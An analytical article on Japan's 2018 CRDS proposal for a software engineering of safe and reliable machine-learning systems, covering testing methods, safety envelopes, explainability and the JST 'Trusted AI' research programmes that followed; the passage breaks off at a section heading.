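# Japan's 2018 proposal for a software engineering of safe and reliable AI systems, and the research funding that followed

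## What problem did the 2018 proposal set out to solve?

In December 2018 the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), a Japanese public think tank, proposed that the country fund "AI software engineering", a new branch of software engineering for systems that contain machine learning. In machine learning, a computer derives its rules from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. CRDS is part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a research funder under the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT). JST later funded several programmes on trustworthy AI, though how much of that funding resulted from the proposal is less clear than the timing suggests.

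CRDS staff survey fields of research, compare Japan with other countries, talk to specialists and officials, and write "strategic proposals" recommending what research the state should prioritize. These proposals are not binding, and CRDS does not award grants, so a body with a budget has to take them up. The 2018 proposal is CRDS's *AI応用システムの安全性・信頼性を確保する新世代ソフトウェア工学の確立* (2018), which has an official English summary, CRDS's *Toward New-generation Software Engineering to Guarantee Safety and Reliability* (2018).

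The work took a little over a year. CRDS began a preliminary study in September 2017, and its staff interviewed 32 experts over the next twelve months. Many came from universities and national laboratories, and others from the car-parts maker Denso, the electronics company NEC, the deep-learning start-up Preferred Networks and the space agency JAXA. On 8 December 2017 CRDS held an afternoon workshop in Tokyo with five outside speakers, and it published the proceedings as *機械学習型システム開発へのパラダイム転換* ("The paradigm shift to machine-learning-based system development"). A drafting team led by Toshikazu Fukushima, a CRDS fellow, started in May 2018. Some of its members came from JST's departments for strategic research and "future creation" research, which are much closer to the agency's funding programmes than a think tank is.

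### One fault detector, built two ways

A programmer who needs an alarm for a machine can write the rule by hand, for example that a temperature reading above 90°C means something is wrong. Alternatively, they can collect readings from the machine in its normal and faulty states, label them, and let a learning algorithm find the boundary between the two groups. CRDS called the first method deductive and the second inductive, and based its proposal on the contrast between them.

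Fukushima had already used the example at the workshop, where it included a message that the system sends to an administrator when the detector finds a fault. Ordinary code handles this message in both versions of the system, so the learned part sits inside a conventional system. CRDS expected developers to keep combining the two methods, so it wanted a software engineering that covers both rather than a separate discipline for machine learning alone.

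Another speaker, Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks, gave an even simpler example. A programmer who knows the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit writes F = 1.8C + 32. Someone who does not know it can buy two thermometers, record pairs of readings, and fit a function to them. Both end up with a function y = f(x), and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) can in principle approximate any such function as closely as one likes. This makes it very attractive for tasks where nobody can write the formula, such as recognising a pedestrian.

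According to CRDS's record of Maruyama's account, machine learning has limits that more careful programming cannot remove. The fitted function works only while future data follow the same probability distribution as past data. Even then, it is close to useless in regions where the training set had no examples. The training set is also a random sample and may be misleading, just as a fair die can come up 1 a hundred times in a row, however unlikely that is. Maruyama therefore concluded that nobody can promise a learned system will be right 100% of the time.

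### Why the V-model fails

Engineers use an established method, the V-model, to give assurances about conventional software. They work down the left arm of the V from requirements to basic design, detailed design and code. They then work up the right arm, testing single units, then combined units, then the whole system, and they check each level of testing against the level of design opposite. The method depends on the assumptions that a large function splits cleanly into smaller ones and that if the small parts are sound, the whole will be too.

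Neither assumption is safe for the learned fault detector. A tester of a simple conventional device, in which button A turns on a light and button B makes a sound, can list every case with its correct result and check each one. Large conventional systems have too many cases to list completely, but their testers can at least work from the written logic, which a learned component lacks. CRDS gave the example of the part of an automated car that perceives its surroundings. It may meet rain, fog, someone running out from behind an obstacle or someone putting their head out of a manhole, and it is unclear how many such cases a tester must try before calling the car safe. Fukushima (2019), in *人間中心AI社会に向けた研究開発の潮流*, a set of lecture slides on research for a human-centred AI society, added that Volvo's commercial system for detecting large animals recognised deer but not kangaroos.

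Building up from tested parts fails for a different reason, the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" (CACE), which CRDS took from a 2014 paper by Google engineers. A programmer can correct one module of a well-structured program without changing the others, but adding one example to a training set may cause the learning algorithm to shift the boundary anywhere, including in places that have already passed their tests. The developer cannot tell how large the change is without testing the whole system again.

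Accidents are also harder to investigate when a system uses a deep neural network. Designers build a conventional system in levels, so investigators can start from what happened and narrow the search level by level until they reach the faulty part. They can't do this with a deep neural network. CRDS was careful about the phrase "black box", because engineers can observe every signal inside the network but struggle to interpret what they observe. CACE makes the search even harder, since the cause may lie in the training data rather than in any component.

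CRDS probably overstated the lack of a specification. Fukushima's 2019 slides attributed the testing problem to machine learning having no specification of correct behaviour, but Maruyama had told the workshop that some learned systems need a more exact specification than ordinary ones. His company had trained model cars to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and adjusts to a numerical reward. If the penalty for a collision is infinite, the car never moves. A human programmer assumes that a car should move, but in reinforcement learning the developer has to state the trade-off between moving and avoiding collisions in numbers. The specification therefore seems to move into the data and the reward, where the V-model gives engineers no way to check it.

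### Is ordinary software any safer?

An obvious reply to all this is that nobody can fully guarantee conventional software either. CRDS heard it repeatedly. Interviewees pointed out that complete verification is impossible for conventional systems too, and that hardware fails and programs have bugs. One noted that limits on testing effort bring an element of chance into ordinary software as well. Maruyama gave the workshop a figure: roughly 0.4 defects per thousand lines of code turn up after release, and safety-critical products do about as badly. He also argued that the V-model mostly certifies the process, by counting things like how often colleagues reviewed the work. A third party holding test data that the developers had never seen could measure the learned product directly, which in his view would be an improvement. (It would be, as far as the test data resemble what the system later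 meets. That is the very condition Maruyama had warned about.)

CRDS acknowledged in a footnote that machine learning is not inherently less safe or lower in quality than conventional software. It also noted some advantages: the learning algorithm itself takes little code, which leaves fewer places for bugs, and a trained model responds quickly and at a steady speed. CRDS was worried that engineers did not yet have methods suited to machine learning.

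Akira Maeda, who oversaw a research area in JST-Mirai, JST's programme for taking research towards practical use, asked the workshop whether the problem was really new. Machines had been reading postal codes for years, he said, and customers had accepted them even though their makers promised only a stated accuracy, not perfection. Maruyama largely conceded the point, and said it was an old problem that customers needed to understand. Fukushima, who knew the mail machines, replied that post offices could be satisfied because they saw how the system performed on huge volumes of real mail every day, evidence that customers elsewhere often lack.

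Shin Nakajima of the National Institute of Informatics distinguished between uncertainty from imperfect modelling and uncertainty from incomplete observation. Developers of conventional software mainly face the first kind. They could reduce it by analysing further, but they stop because of cost. Developers of learned systems face the second kind. They see only a sample of the underlying distribution, so analysing that sample further will not remove the uncertainty. Nakajima also compared the inputs to the two kinds of system. A programmer can require a function's input to lie between 1 and 10 and reject anything else, but nobody knows how to write an equally precise condition for a set of photographs of roads.

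Society already had ways of living with imperfect software, and one interviewee described them as a settled approach to accepting risk. No such approach existed in 2018 for learned components in dangerous settings. This claim is narrower than the talk of a "paradigm shift" suggests, but easier to defend.

### The harm so far, and where it would matter

The CRDS team cited a handful of incidents to show that the danger was real. Researchers had altered images of stop signs so slightly that a person would ignore the change, but a neural network read them as speed-limit signs. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in March 2016, after malicious users taught it to repeat bigotry and conspiracy theories. The team also cited reports of face recognition that made more errors for certain races and of an Amazon hiring tool that discriminated against women.

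These examples are uneven as evidence. The stop-sign case was an experiment that caused no crashes, and Tay was an embarrassment. The bias cases harmed real people, but better component testing would only partly address that kind of harm, since the tools had reproduced patterns in their data. None of the four was the kind of accident CRDS feared most, a physical failure that engineers could neither prevent nor explain. That part of the argument was a forecast, and its strength depended on where companies would use machine learning next.

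To say where, CRDS proposed three measures of how critical quality assurance is for a given use:

- the severity of a mistake;
- the share of the decision that people leave to AI, which is high if the system acts on the output directly and low if a person takes it as advice;
- the difficulty of controlling the environment in which the system runs.

Product recommendations in an online shop score low. Customers can ignore a bad suggestion, and they still decide what to buy. The shop controls the setting and gets new data daily, so it can release the system first and judge it by results. Automated driving scores high. A mistake can kill someone, the output of a fully automated car goes straight to the steering and brakes, and no one controls the weather or the people who step into the road. Such a system has to be assured before release, and the methods for doing that were missing. CRDS argued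 that companies had started with uses like recommendations more than ten years earlier and were now attempting uses like automated driving.

CRDS also charted whole industries on the first two measures, but admitted that this was rather forced because uses within one industry differ so much. The measures seem more useful for individual applications.

### Quality as an industrial strategy

CRDS had an economic motive as well as a safety one. It feared that Japan's software companies and system integrators, whose staff had trained in the deductive method, would lose their competitiveness if they could not adapt. It also saw an opportunity, and its summary ends with the aim of raising Japan's competitiveness "by using the quality of its AI and machine learning as an advantage". It reasoned roughly that without quality standards, cheap and poor AI products from abroad might flood the Japanese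 market and cause accidents, after which heavy regulation would shrink the domestic industry. Standards based on sound research would let companies prove the quality of their products, which Japanese companies expected to be high.

This assumed that Japan had a lead to exploit, and CRDS believed it had a slight one. Several Japanese groups were already working on the problem. In January 2018 Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018) ran a workshop session on the premise that conventional software engineering hardly worked at all for machine learning, a much stronger claim than CRDS's "not always applicable". In March JAXA and the Japanese carmakers' association announced joint work on software quality. In April the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology set up a research group on machine learning systems engineering, MLSE, and 27 founding individuals and organisations from industry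 and universities launched QA4AI, a consortium on quality assurance for AI products. More than 500 people came to MLSE's opening symposium in May. In the month the proposal appeared, researchers met in Nara for iMLSE's *1st International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (2018). *機械学習工学* (2019), a magazine issue on the new field, compared the situation to the "software crisis" of about fifty years before, when projects ran late and over budget until researchers worked out the methods that became software engineering.

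Work was also under way in other countries. Tesla's head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, had popularised the idea of learned programs as "Software 2.0". The American defence research agency DARPA was funding programmes on explainable AI and on the safety of autonomous systems, the German economics ministry had a project on testing automated cars, and Polytechnique Montréal had opened an initiative on software engineering for machine learning. When asked at the workshop who was furthest along in practice, Maruyama named Google. The case for a Japanese lead rested largely on counting societies, symposia and consortia, and all 32 of CRDS's interviewees worked at Japanese institutions. Japan may well have organised early, but this evidence does not show that it was ahead in the engineering.

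The last part of the argument was that neither of two government councils dealt with how an engineer might build a system that satisfied principles for a human-centred AI society. By 2018, one council was coordinating three ministries' funding of AI technology and the other was drafting those principles. CRDS's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム・情報科学技術分野* (2019), a survey of information science, describes this engineering work as a neglected "solution layer" between the technology below and society above. The proposal was meant to fill part of that layer with four lines of basic research and advice on how to fund them.

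The government had begun to address this gap before CRDS published its proposal. In September 2018, a panel of government advisers put forward a draft AI strategy whose overview listed "AI engineering" among its targets. CRDS noted this in a footnote and took "AI engineering" to include the subject of its proposal. Later funding may therefore not be due to the proposal alone.

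## What did the proposal recommend?

CRDS asked for two kinds of research. The first would map the whole discipline, so that researchers working on separate techniques could see what was still missing. The second was basic research on four problems that CRDS did not expect companies to solve alone. It also made five recommendations to the government for funding the work.

### A map of the discipline

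CRDS started its map from the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK), an IEEE Computer Society guide that sorts what software engineers should know into fifteen areas. CRDS listed what machine learning would add to each area.

In software design, for example, engineers would also have to divide the work between coded and learned parts, and design training data that express the requirements. In maintenance, they would have to watch for changes in the environment since the first training and retrain the model when necessary. Configuration management, which for ordinary software mostly means tracking versions of the code, would extend to the training data, the training history and the trained models. This last addition is probably the easiest to justify, because a team that has lost its training data cannot rebuild its product from the code alone.

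The extended guide already had a working name, MLSEBOK, from a July 2018 workshop held by the MLSE research group, where several participants had suggested something similar. CRDS called its own table a rough map, and some entries are only a word or two long. CRDS thought a proper version would also have to cover safety engineering and systems engineering, because customers need the whole machine to be safe, not only its software. It expected the discipline to take about ten years to establish.

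### Why the state should pay for theory

To choose the four problems, CRDS drew up a table of twelve technical issues. Six concerned machine learning itself and six concerned the whole system around it. For each issue it wrote down two ways to make progress. Approach A collects and organises lessons from industrial practice, while Approach B is academic research on theory and principles. Four of the twelve rows give the idea:

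| Issue | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data (machine learning itself) | Build up know-how about the amount and distribution of data | Find a theory and measures of data quality that minimise unforeseen cases and weaknesses |
| Fairness of results (machine learning itself) | Leave sensitive variables out of the training | Find a theory of how to learn fairly |
| Unforeseen situations (whole system) | Restrict use, and design recovery, from experience | Detect such situations on theoretical grounds and design the best recovery |
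| Estimating the work (whole system) | Estimate from past projects | Model the uncertainties and the work of resolving them |

CRDS expected industry to pursue Approach A without prompting, because companies were already alarmed and had products to ship. It doubted that this would be enough, since modest improvements to old methods would not deal with the uncertainty inherent in machine learning. Only a few academic researchers in Japan were working on the theory, so public money would make the most difference there.

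The proposal then selected the entries in the Approach B column where theory seemed necessary or especially useful, and grouped them into four challenges. These choices were a matter of judgement, and most of the selected entries concerned safety and reliability. The proposal left project management and cost estimation largely to industry.

The argument for funding theory seems sound to me as far as it goes, but even if industry pursues Approach A, everyone else may have little to learn from or organise. One interviewee told CRDS that companies like Google were surely doing something about quality, but that their methods depended on the application and nobody had yet turned them into a systematic body of knowledge.

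### Judging the data and testing the model

The first challenge was quality assurance for machine learning itself. The training data largely determine how accurate a model is and where it will behave in ways its developers don't expect, so CRDS wanted theories and tests for evaluating the data set as well as the program. It listed several techniques that researchers in Japan and elsewhere had begun to develop.

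Neuron coverage adapts an old idea from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run. A neural network consists of many units, called neurons, that each respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. The tester records which neurons the existing tests activate, then generates inputs that activate more of them. If a thousand test images activate only 600 of 1,000 neurons, the other 400 may contribute to behaviour that nobody has examined.

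Metamorphic testing instead uses known relations between inputs and outputs. Suppose a developer has 1,000 road photographs, each labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Mirroring a photograph, darkening it slightly or adding light rain should not change the label. The developer can apply these changes singly or together, in seven combinations, to create 7,000 more tests without any new labelling. Sometimes the output should change in a predictable way. If the detector also reports position, and finds a pedestrian 300 pixels from the left edge of an image 1,000 pixels wide, it should find the same pedestrian at 700 pixels in the mirror image, and any other answer reveals a fault.

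The relation can expose a fault even in an unlabelled photograph, because the two answers have to agree whatever the right answer is. This is useful where nobody can write a full specification. But a detector that misses the pedestrian in both pictures will pass the check. The tester also has to choose relations that hold, since mirroring a sign that says "turn left", for example, changes its meaning.

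CRDS also mentioned search-based testing, in which an algorithm looks for the inputs that score highest on a measure the tester chooses, such as closeness to a failure. All of these methods produce more tests, but it is less clear that they produce the right ones. In its 2021 survey of the field, CRDS wrote that the usefulness and limits of neuron coverage and related ideas had not yet been determined. Two years later, it still could not tell whether the testing methods were worth their cost in real development.

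Fairness was part of the same challenge. A developer who deletes race from the training data may still get a discriminatory model if another variable, such as address, is closely correlated with race. CRDS drew on the work of Toshihiro Kamishima, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), who divided the problem into detecting unfairness and preventing it. Preventing unfairness usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for each application.

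### Making a system safe around a part that can fail

The second challenge was to build a system that stays safe when its learned part is wrong. Engineers can try this even if nobody can guarantee that the learned part is correct. I think it was the most practical of the four challenges.

One method is the "safety envelope". Engineers use conventional reasoning to work out which actions are safe, and the learned part may choose only among those. For example, suppose a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared is 40 metres from a stationary obstacle. Ignoring reaction time, its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so it can stop in time from at most 20 metres per second. If the learned planner outputs 25, the system rejects it, because the car would need 62.5 metres to stop. The guarantee comes from the formula, so it holds even if engineers can't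 explain how the planner works. CRDS took its example of the method from Ichiro Hasuo of the National Institute of Informatics, who was leading a JST-funded project on applying mathematical proof to such systems.

CRDS wrote that this method can guarantee safety even when the system contains machine learning, but that is true only if the inputs to the formula are correct. In an automated car, the 40-metre figure may come from a learned component. If that component fails to detect the obstacle, the envelope will permit a speed that is safe only on an empty road.

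This is one reason to monitor the system while it runs. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme was developing monitors that compare a system's inputs and outputs with its expected behaviour and start a prepared response, such as stopping, if they diverge from it. An interviewee told CRDS that the distribution of the inputs should be monitored too, in case it drifted from that of the training data. Others suggested separating functions that protect life from those that are only convenient, and backing up the learned part with a different method for the same task.

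CRDS also pointed to STAMP/STPA, a method developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding out in advance what could go wrong. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, which can come from the way working components interact, whereas traditional analysis considers how each component might break. STPA is the procedure for finding these control failures. For the command "brake", an analyst would ask what happens if the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too late or cancels it too soon. For example, if a detector switches back and forth between "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the braking software restarts its calculation each time, the car could brake too late although no component has broken. JAXA and the Japanese carmakers' association were looking at this method for systems containing AI.

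Rare situations are also hard to test because a test fleet may never encounter them. CRDS reported that Waymo, Google's sister company for automated driving, had driven 10 million miles on public roads and 7 billion in simulation. NEC and AIST had combined simulation with machine learning to search for the rare conditions that cause failures, which is more efficient than waiting for them to occur by chance. Both approaches depend on how closely the simulator resembles real roads.

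### Three routes to an explanation

The third challenge was the black-box problem. CRDS wanted designers and users to be able to predict what a system would do, and investigators to be able to find out why it had failed. It also cited the transparency requirements in the European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018.

Some kinds of machine learning are easy to read. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions, and linear regression is a weighted sum. These methods tend to be less accurate than deep learning, so the aim was to get accuracy and readability together. CRDS took three routes to this from Explainable AI (XAI), the DARPA programme running from 2017 to 2021:

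- **Deep explanation** examines the inside of a neural network and reports what influenced its answer, for instance with a heat map over the parts of a photograph that mattered most.
- **Interpretable models** start with a readable method and try to make it more accurate. NEC had been selling one since 2012, which sorts cases with a kind of decision tree and fits a regression formula to each group.
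- **Model induction** leaves the black box alone and builds a simpler model that imitates it. An engineer could feed thousands of readings to a neural fault detector, record its answers and train a decision tree to reproduce them.

Each method has a weakness. A heat map shows where the network responded but not how it interpreted that region, a readable model may never become accurate enough, and an imitation of the network can differ from it in the unusual case that causes an accident. In its 2023 survey, CRDS warned that explanations are approximations and that someone could construct a misleading one to make an unfair model look fair.

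DARPA also had a different purpose from CRDS. It wanted soldiers and intelligence analysts to understand the machines they worked with, and CRDS noticed that DARPA's programme never mentioned quality assurance. DARPA apparently assumed that people who knew why a system produced a result could judge whether it was working properly. This is plausible for an analyst studying a video, but less so for a passenger in an automated car, who would have no time to read an explanation before a crash. For such systems, explanations are mainly useful during design and after an accident.

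### Combining learning with reasoning

The fourth challenge was to combine machine learning, which works upwards from data, with symbolic reasoning, which works downwards from explicit knowledge and rules. CRDS gave the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten top professional Go players. AlphaGo treats the game as a tree of moves and replies, which is far too large to search completely. It uses deep learning to estimate which branches are promising and searches those first.

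A Japanese project split driving tasks between two parts in a similar way. A learned part recognised the situation from sensor data, and a second part used a structured knowledge base to infer what dangers might follow.

CRDS admitted that this challenge overlapped with whole-system safety and the black-box problem, since a reasoning component can restrain a learned one and is easier to understand. It kept the topic separate because combining the two might have other benefits, such as solving problems more efficiently. This is reasonable, but the topic fits the proposal less well than the others, because assurance, safety and explanation are problems, while combining learning with reasoning is a technique that might solve several of them. AlphaGo is also an odd model for safety engineering, because Go has fixed rules and does not present the unexpected situations that occur in the real world.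 In March 2020 CRDS published a separate strategic proposal on the subject, which it called "fourth-generation AI".

### What large language models changed

The 2018 agenda assumed that developers would collect examples, train a model for one task and put it into a product. That description does not fully cover large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can do many tasks on request. In its 2023 survey, CRDS kept most of the agenda and added the use of generative AI to write software and ways to assure the quality of that software.

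In a 2024 proposal on next-generation AI models, CRDS went further and suggested that developing a system by writing prompts, or instructions in ordinary language, might be a new paradigm after the deductive and inductive ones. It called for research on the safety of systems built this way and on methods for users to check the quality of a model. Such methods matter because a company that rents a language model usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't simply follow the 2018 advice to start by judging the data set.

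CRDS's *人工知能研究の新潮流2025* (2025), a report on trends in AI research, describes a shift from ethical principles towards dealing with risks and threats. CRDS's survey for the 2025 fiscal year now lists AI software engineering as one of several "AI risk countermeasures", alongside measures against fake content, AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves).

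### How to spend the money

In its 2018 funding advice, CRDS said that neither Japan's existing top-down programmes nor the government's general research grants suited a field that started from a problem. The top-down programmes, in its view, mostly pushed technologies. The state picked one, such as quantum computing, paid researchers to improve it and hoped that uses would follow. The general grants let academics choose their own subjects.

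CRDS therefore recommended that a programme define the problem clearly and leave the method open. Several teams would try different solutions in parallel, and reviews known as stage gates would decide during the work which of them kept their funding. The programme would then combine the best approaches, and companies would compete to turn the result into products. CRDS wanted the state to do this early, and complained that technology-push schemes tended to invest once a field was already crowded. (The fourth challenge sits a little awkwardly with this advice, since it specifies the method.)

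The proposal also recommended that AI researchers and software engineers work in the same teams. Its criticism of Japanese universities was fairly blunt for a public body, though it allowed for many exceptions. It said that academics needed to work more with real data and tended to undervalue the skill of building software. It added that companies often complained that university research on software engineering had lost touch with how they worked.

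For similar reasons, CRDS wanted academic research and training, field trials, and standards to advance together. Separate groups had already formed for each, so it called for a coordinating body to direct them and saw this as one of the state's main roles.

The proposal recommended starting with automated driving. Companies were competing internationally and carmakers already felt the urgency, so methods that worked for cars had a good chance of spreading to other industries. But an interviewee had warned CRDS that this competition was so fierce, and so much of the work secret, that it was difficult to set standards.

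Finally, CRDS advised Japan to move quickly, while it still had what CRDS believed was a slight lead. It also advised working with other countries, because a standard used only in Japan would do little for Japanese exporters. CRDS's own later surveys show little sign of the lead. The 2021 survey gave Japan, the United States and Europe the same mark in both basic and applied research, and described Japan's pool of basic researchers as thin. In 2023 CRDS raised China to that mark too. These grades are broad and based on expert judgement, so they could miss a small lead, but they do not support a strategy that depends on one.

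### Standards and rights

CRDS also made two requests that were not for basic research. It wanted the government to work on safety standards and a way for third parties to evaluate systems against them. Interviewees had described a commercial need for this. A company that trains a model for a client has to agree with the client on what counts as acceptable, but many such deals went ahead with the criteria left vague.

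The other request concerned intellectual property in trained models. As CRDS explained in 2021, someone can reuse a model by copying it, training it further on new data, or combining its outputs with those of other models. They can also "distil" it by recording its outputs for many inputs and training a new model on them. The distilled model may behave much like the original without containing any of it, so a rule against copying would not obviously cover it.

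In 2023, CRDS was still asking for legislation on these rights, a body to certify AI systems, and a coordinating body to direct the work.

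## How did it feed into the CREST and PRESTO programmes on trusted AI?

MEXT sets "strategic objectives" for JST's basic research programmes, which include CREST, which funds teams, and PRESTO, which funds individual researchers. JST then opens research areas under each objective and appoints a senior academic as research supervisor to choose and oversee the projects in each area. For fiscal 2020, MEXT set an objective called "Trusted AI", and JST opened one area in CREST and one in PRESTO. The proposal probably contributed to this, but MEXT did not credit it in its summary of the objective, and most of the CREST teams did not work on software engineering.

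### From "AI engineering" to "Trusted AI"

The policy had begun to take shape before CRDS published its proposal on AI software engineering in December 2018. In mid-2018 the cabinet set up an Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, and a panel of experts started advising on AI after its first meeting on 27 July. The panel's draft strategy of 28 September referred to "AI engineering", so the phrase cannot have come from the proposal. It could have come from CRDS's ideas, since its staff had been interviewing people for a year and had published their workshop proceedings in March. But the MLSE research group and the QA4AI consortium had been spreading similar ideas since April.

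In March 2019 the council adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The Cabinet Office lists seven principles: human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness together with accountability and transparency. On 11 June the council adopted AI Strategy 2019, *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019), in which the government called for "Trusted Quality AI".

Toshikazu Fukushima, who had led the work on the proposal, explained the subject to journalists at a JST press briefing on 22 January 2020. In his slides for CRDS, he described six problems. Four were familiar from 2018: black boxes, bias, vulnerability to unexpected or hostile inputs, and quality assurance. The other two were fake videos and the manipulation of opinion through social media. Fukushima presented AI software engineering as the answer to the first four, and a separate line of research on helping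 people make up their own minds as the answer to the others.

The strategic objective has much the same breadth. In MEXT's *Trusted AI*, an English summary, the ministry set three targets:

1. new technologies that overcome the limits of current AI;
2. technologies that ensure the reliability and safety of AI systems;
3. technologies that ensure the reliability of data and support decision making and consensus building.

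### Whose idea was it?

There is a decent case for crediting CRDS. It belongs to JST, and staff from JST's funding departments had helped draft the proposal. The second target is very close to the proposal's title. The other two targets also resemble CRDS's work. It had published a proposal on decision making and consensus building in March 2018, and its proposal on fourth-generation AI, about overcoming the limits of deep learning, was due in March 2020. On this reading, MEXT's objective looks like a combination of three CRDS proposals, one of them on AI software engineering.

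However, this is an inference from wording and dates. MEXT cited two documents as background, the Social Principles and the AI Strategy 2019, and mentioned that industry had begun to look for solutions through consortia. Its summary did not mention CRDS, but it was only a few paragraphs long, so the omission proves little. Fukushima could have claimed credit in January 2020, but his slides list the AI Strategy 2019 among recent developments in the field, alongside DARPA's programmes, without attributing it to the proposal. He also showed that the European Commission, the IEEE and the OECD had all issued principles or guidelines for AI. MEXT would have had reasons to fund this subject even if CRDS had never written about it.

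The overlap in people is easier to document. Three of the experts whom CRDS had interviewed, Fuyuki Ishikawa, Naoaki Okazaki and Hironobu Fujiyoshi, later became advisers to the PRESTO area. Toshihiro Kamishima, whose work on fairness CRDS had used, advised the CREST area. Fukushima's 2020 slides also showed work by Isao Echizen, Kentaro Inui and Takayuki Ito, who went on to lead three of the first five CREST teams. But he had used their work to illustrate fake detection, fact-checking and large-scale discussion, which all belonged to the line on human decisions. These links are therefore better evidence that the March 2018 proposal fed into the programmes than that the software engineering proposal did. Such links would also be expected in a fairly small research community, where a think tank and a funder will often ask the same people.

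CRDS certainly influenced the CREST area later. Akiko Aizawa of the National Institute of Informatics, the area's research supervisor, reported in a review file prepared for JST in February 2025 that Fukushima helped to organise a special session on AI governance and quality guidelines. She also reported that he proposed seminars on earlier research into trust, and that the area based its discussions on their materials. This influence came from his newer work on trust, several years after MEXT had set the objective.

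### What the call kept, and what it added

Aizawa gave applicants nine examples of suitable topics, and her review file lists the teams she later placed under each. Five of the nine resemble CRDS's challenges. The first two columns below pair these topics and challenges by wording alone, while the third follows JST's own list.

| CRDS's challenge in 2018 | Nearest topic in the CREST call | Teams JST listed there |
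|---|---|---|
| Quality of machine learning itself | Processing data, for example to remove bias | Echizen (fake media) |
| Safety of the whole system | Coping with unforeseen cases and changing conditions | Mori (surgical robots), Takamaeda (distributed learning) |
| Safety of the whole system | Reliability, safety and quality assurance of AI systems as a whole | Kashima (human-AI problem solving), Takamaeda, Shimada (education data) |
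| The black-box problem | Explaining the grounds for a judgement | Inui (language), Mori, Takeuchi (statistics), Yamada (human-AI decisions), Sugiyama (logic), Shimada and others |
| Combining learning with reasoning | Fusing deep learning with reasoning from knowledge | Inui, Sugiyama |

All four challenges therefore appear in the programmes' written aims. The funded teams match them less closely, especially in the third row, which is closest to the proposal's main concern. Hisashi Kashima's team studies how crowds of people and AI can solve problems together, and Atsushi Shimada's predicts which students are likely to drop out of a course. Aizawa's descriptions of the twelve projects do not mention neuron coverage, metamorphic testing or safety envelopes. The projects are a much closer match on explanation and on combining learning with reasoning, which had seemed out of place in 2018.

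The other four topics were learning from few labelled examples, borrowing principles from the brain, detecting fakes, and helping people to decide or agree. The last two brought in work that had little to do with building safe software. Echizen's team developed SYNTHETIQ VISION, a program that detects faked videos of faces, and has licensed it to several Japanese companies. Ito's team studied whether AI can help people who distrust each other by putting software agents into online discussions. It ran four experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan with between 20 and 200 participants, and reported that prejudice between ethnic groups, and anxiety about the other group, fell when the agents encouraged discussion and rose when they did not. The trials were small and relied on questionnaires.

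JST (2021) told applicants that one of the area's important missions was to work out what "trustworthiness" meant, with the help of many kinds of researchers and other interested parties. Aizawa therefore encouraged teams to include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists where the work needed them. CRDS, by contrast, had wanted to bring AI researchers together with software engineers. Ten of Aizawa's twelve advisers came from technical fields, including one software engineering specialist, Hironori Washizaki, and the other two came from law or ethics.

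### Twelve teams and no stage gates

Over three annual calls, from 2020 to 2022, the area received 128 applications and accepted 12, or 9%. In 2021 and 2022 it also invited joint proposals with French researchers, but accepted none of the eight it received. Each team had five and a half years and could request up to 300 million yen in direct costs. As of November 2024, total funding for the twelve teams, including money still to be spent, was about 3.73 billion yen. The first five teams' terms ran to March 2026, and the last three have until March 2028.

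CRDS had recommended stage gates, but Aizawa spread each budget over the whole period and required clear milestones for a mid-term evaluation. She expected teams to have trouble recruiting, partly because of the pay and conditions they could offer, and thought a stable budget would help. In its 2022 call, JST asked for goals for the full term and a milestone after three years (JST, 2022).

CREST's rules did not require this choice. An earlier CREST area on AI had started its projects small, then used a stage gate to select about 60% of them for a second phase, according to JST's final evaluation, *CREST｢イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化｣研究領域事後評価報告書*. But stage gates suit teams that are attempting the same problem, as CRDS had planned. Aizawa's teams were working on music recommendation, surgery, landslides, school data and much else, so reviewers would probably have struggled to compare them.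 Funding twelve different problems was the larger departure from CRDS's advice.

### The work closest to the proposal

The work of Ichiro Takeuchi's team at Nagoya University is probably the closest to what CRDS meant by research on theory. The team uses a method called selective inference to develop statistical tests for the outputs of deep learning.

Suppose a neural network marks a spot on a brain scan as abnormal, and a doctor wants to know whether the spot differs from the tissue around it. An ordinary statistical test is too easy to pass, because the network chose the spot for looking unusual. If you test 20 independent patches of pure noise at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Selective inference recalculates the probability that noise would produce such a difference, given that the network picked this spot. Pure noise then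 passes only 5% of the time, however the network searched.

Takeuchi's team has applied this test to several kinds of network, including image-recognition models, where it checks attention maps, a kind of heat map. Aizawa described it as the first test of deep learning models with a theoretical guarantee for limited samples. It addresses one weakness of heat maps, which is that they may highlight areas with no real feature. A significant result does not make the diagnosis right, since a network can draw the wrong conclusion from a real feature. The team is also working with manufacturers on quality assurance for products that use AI.

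Mahito Sugiyama's team at the National Institute of Informatics combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning. It expresses logical rules as operations on tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. Neural networks already use tensors, so an engineer can combine the rules with a trained network. In a driving system, one rule might be that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. The team's system for adding such rules to object recognition won first and third place in the ROAD-R Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. This was one of the few times the area dealt with automated driving, which CRDS had wanted to put first. Success in the competition does not show that the system is ready for use in a car, and a rule about traffic lights does not help if the network fails to detect the light.

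Shinya Takamaeda's team at the University of Tokyo came closer to building whole systems. The team uses federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central computer. One group used satellite data to monitor landslides in Shizuoka, and local officials and construction companies have confirmed that the system is useful.

### What does "trusted" mean?

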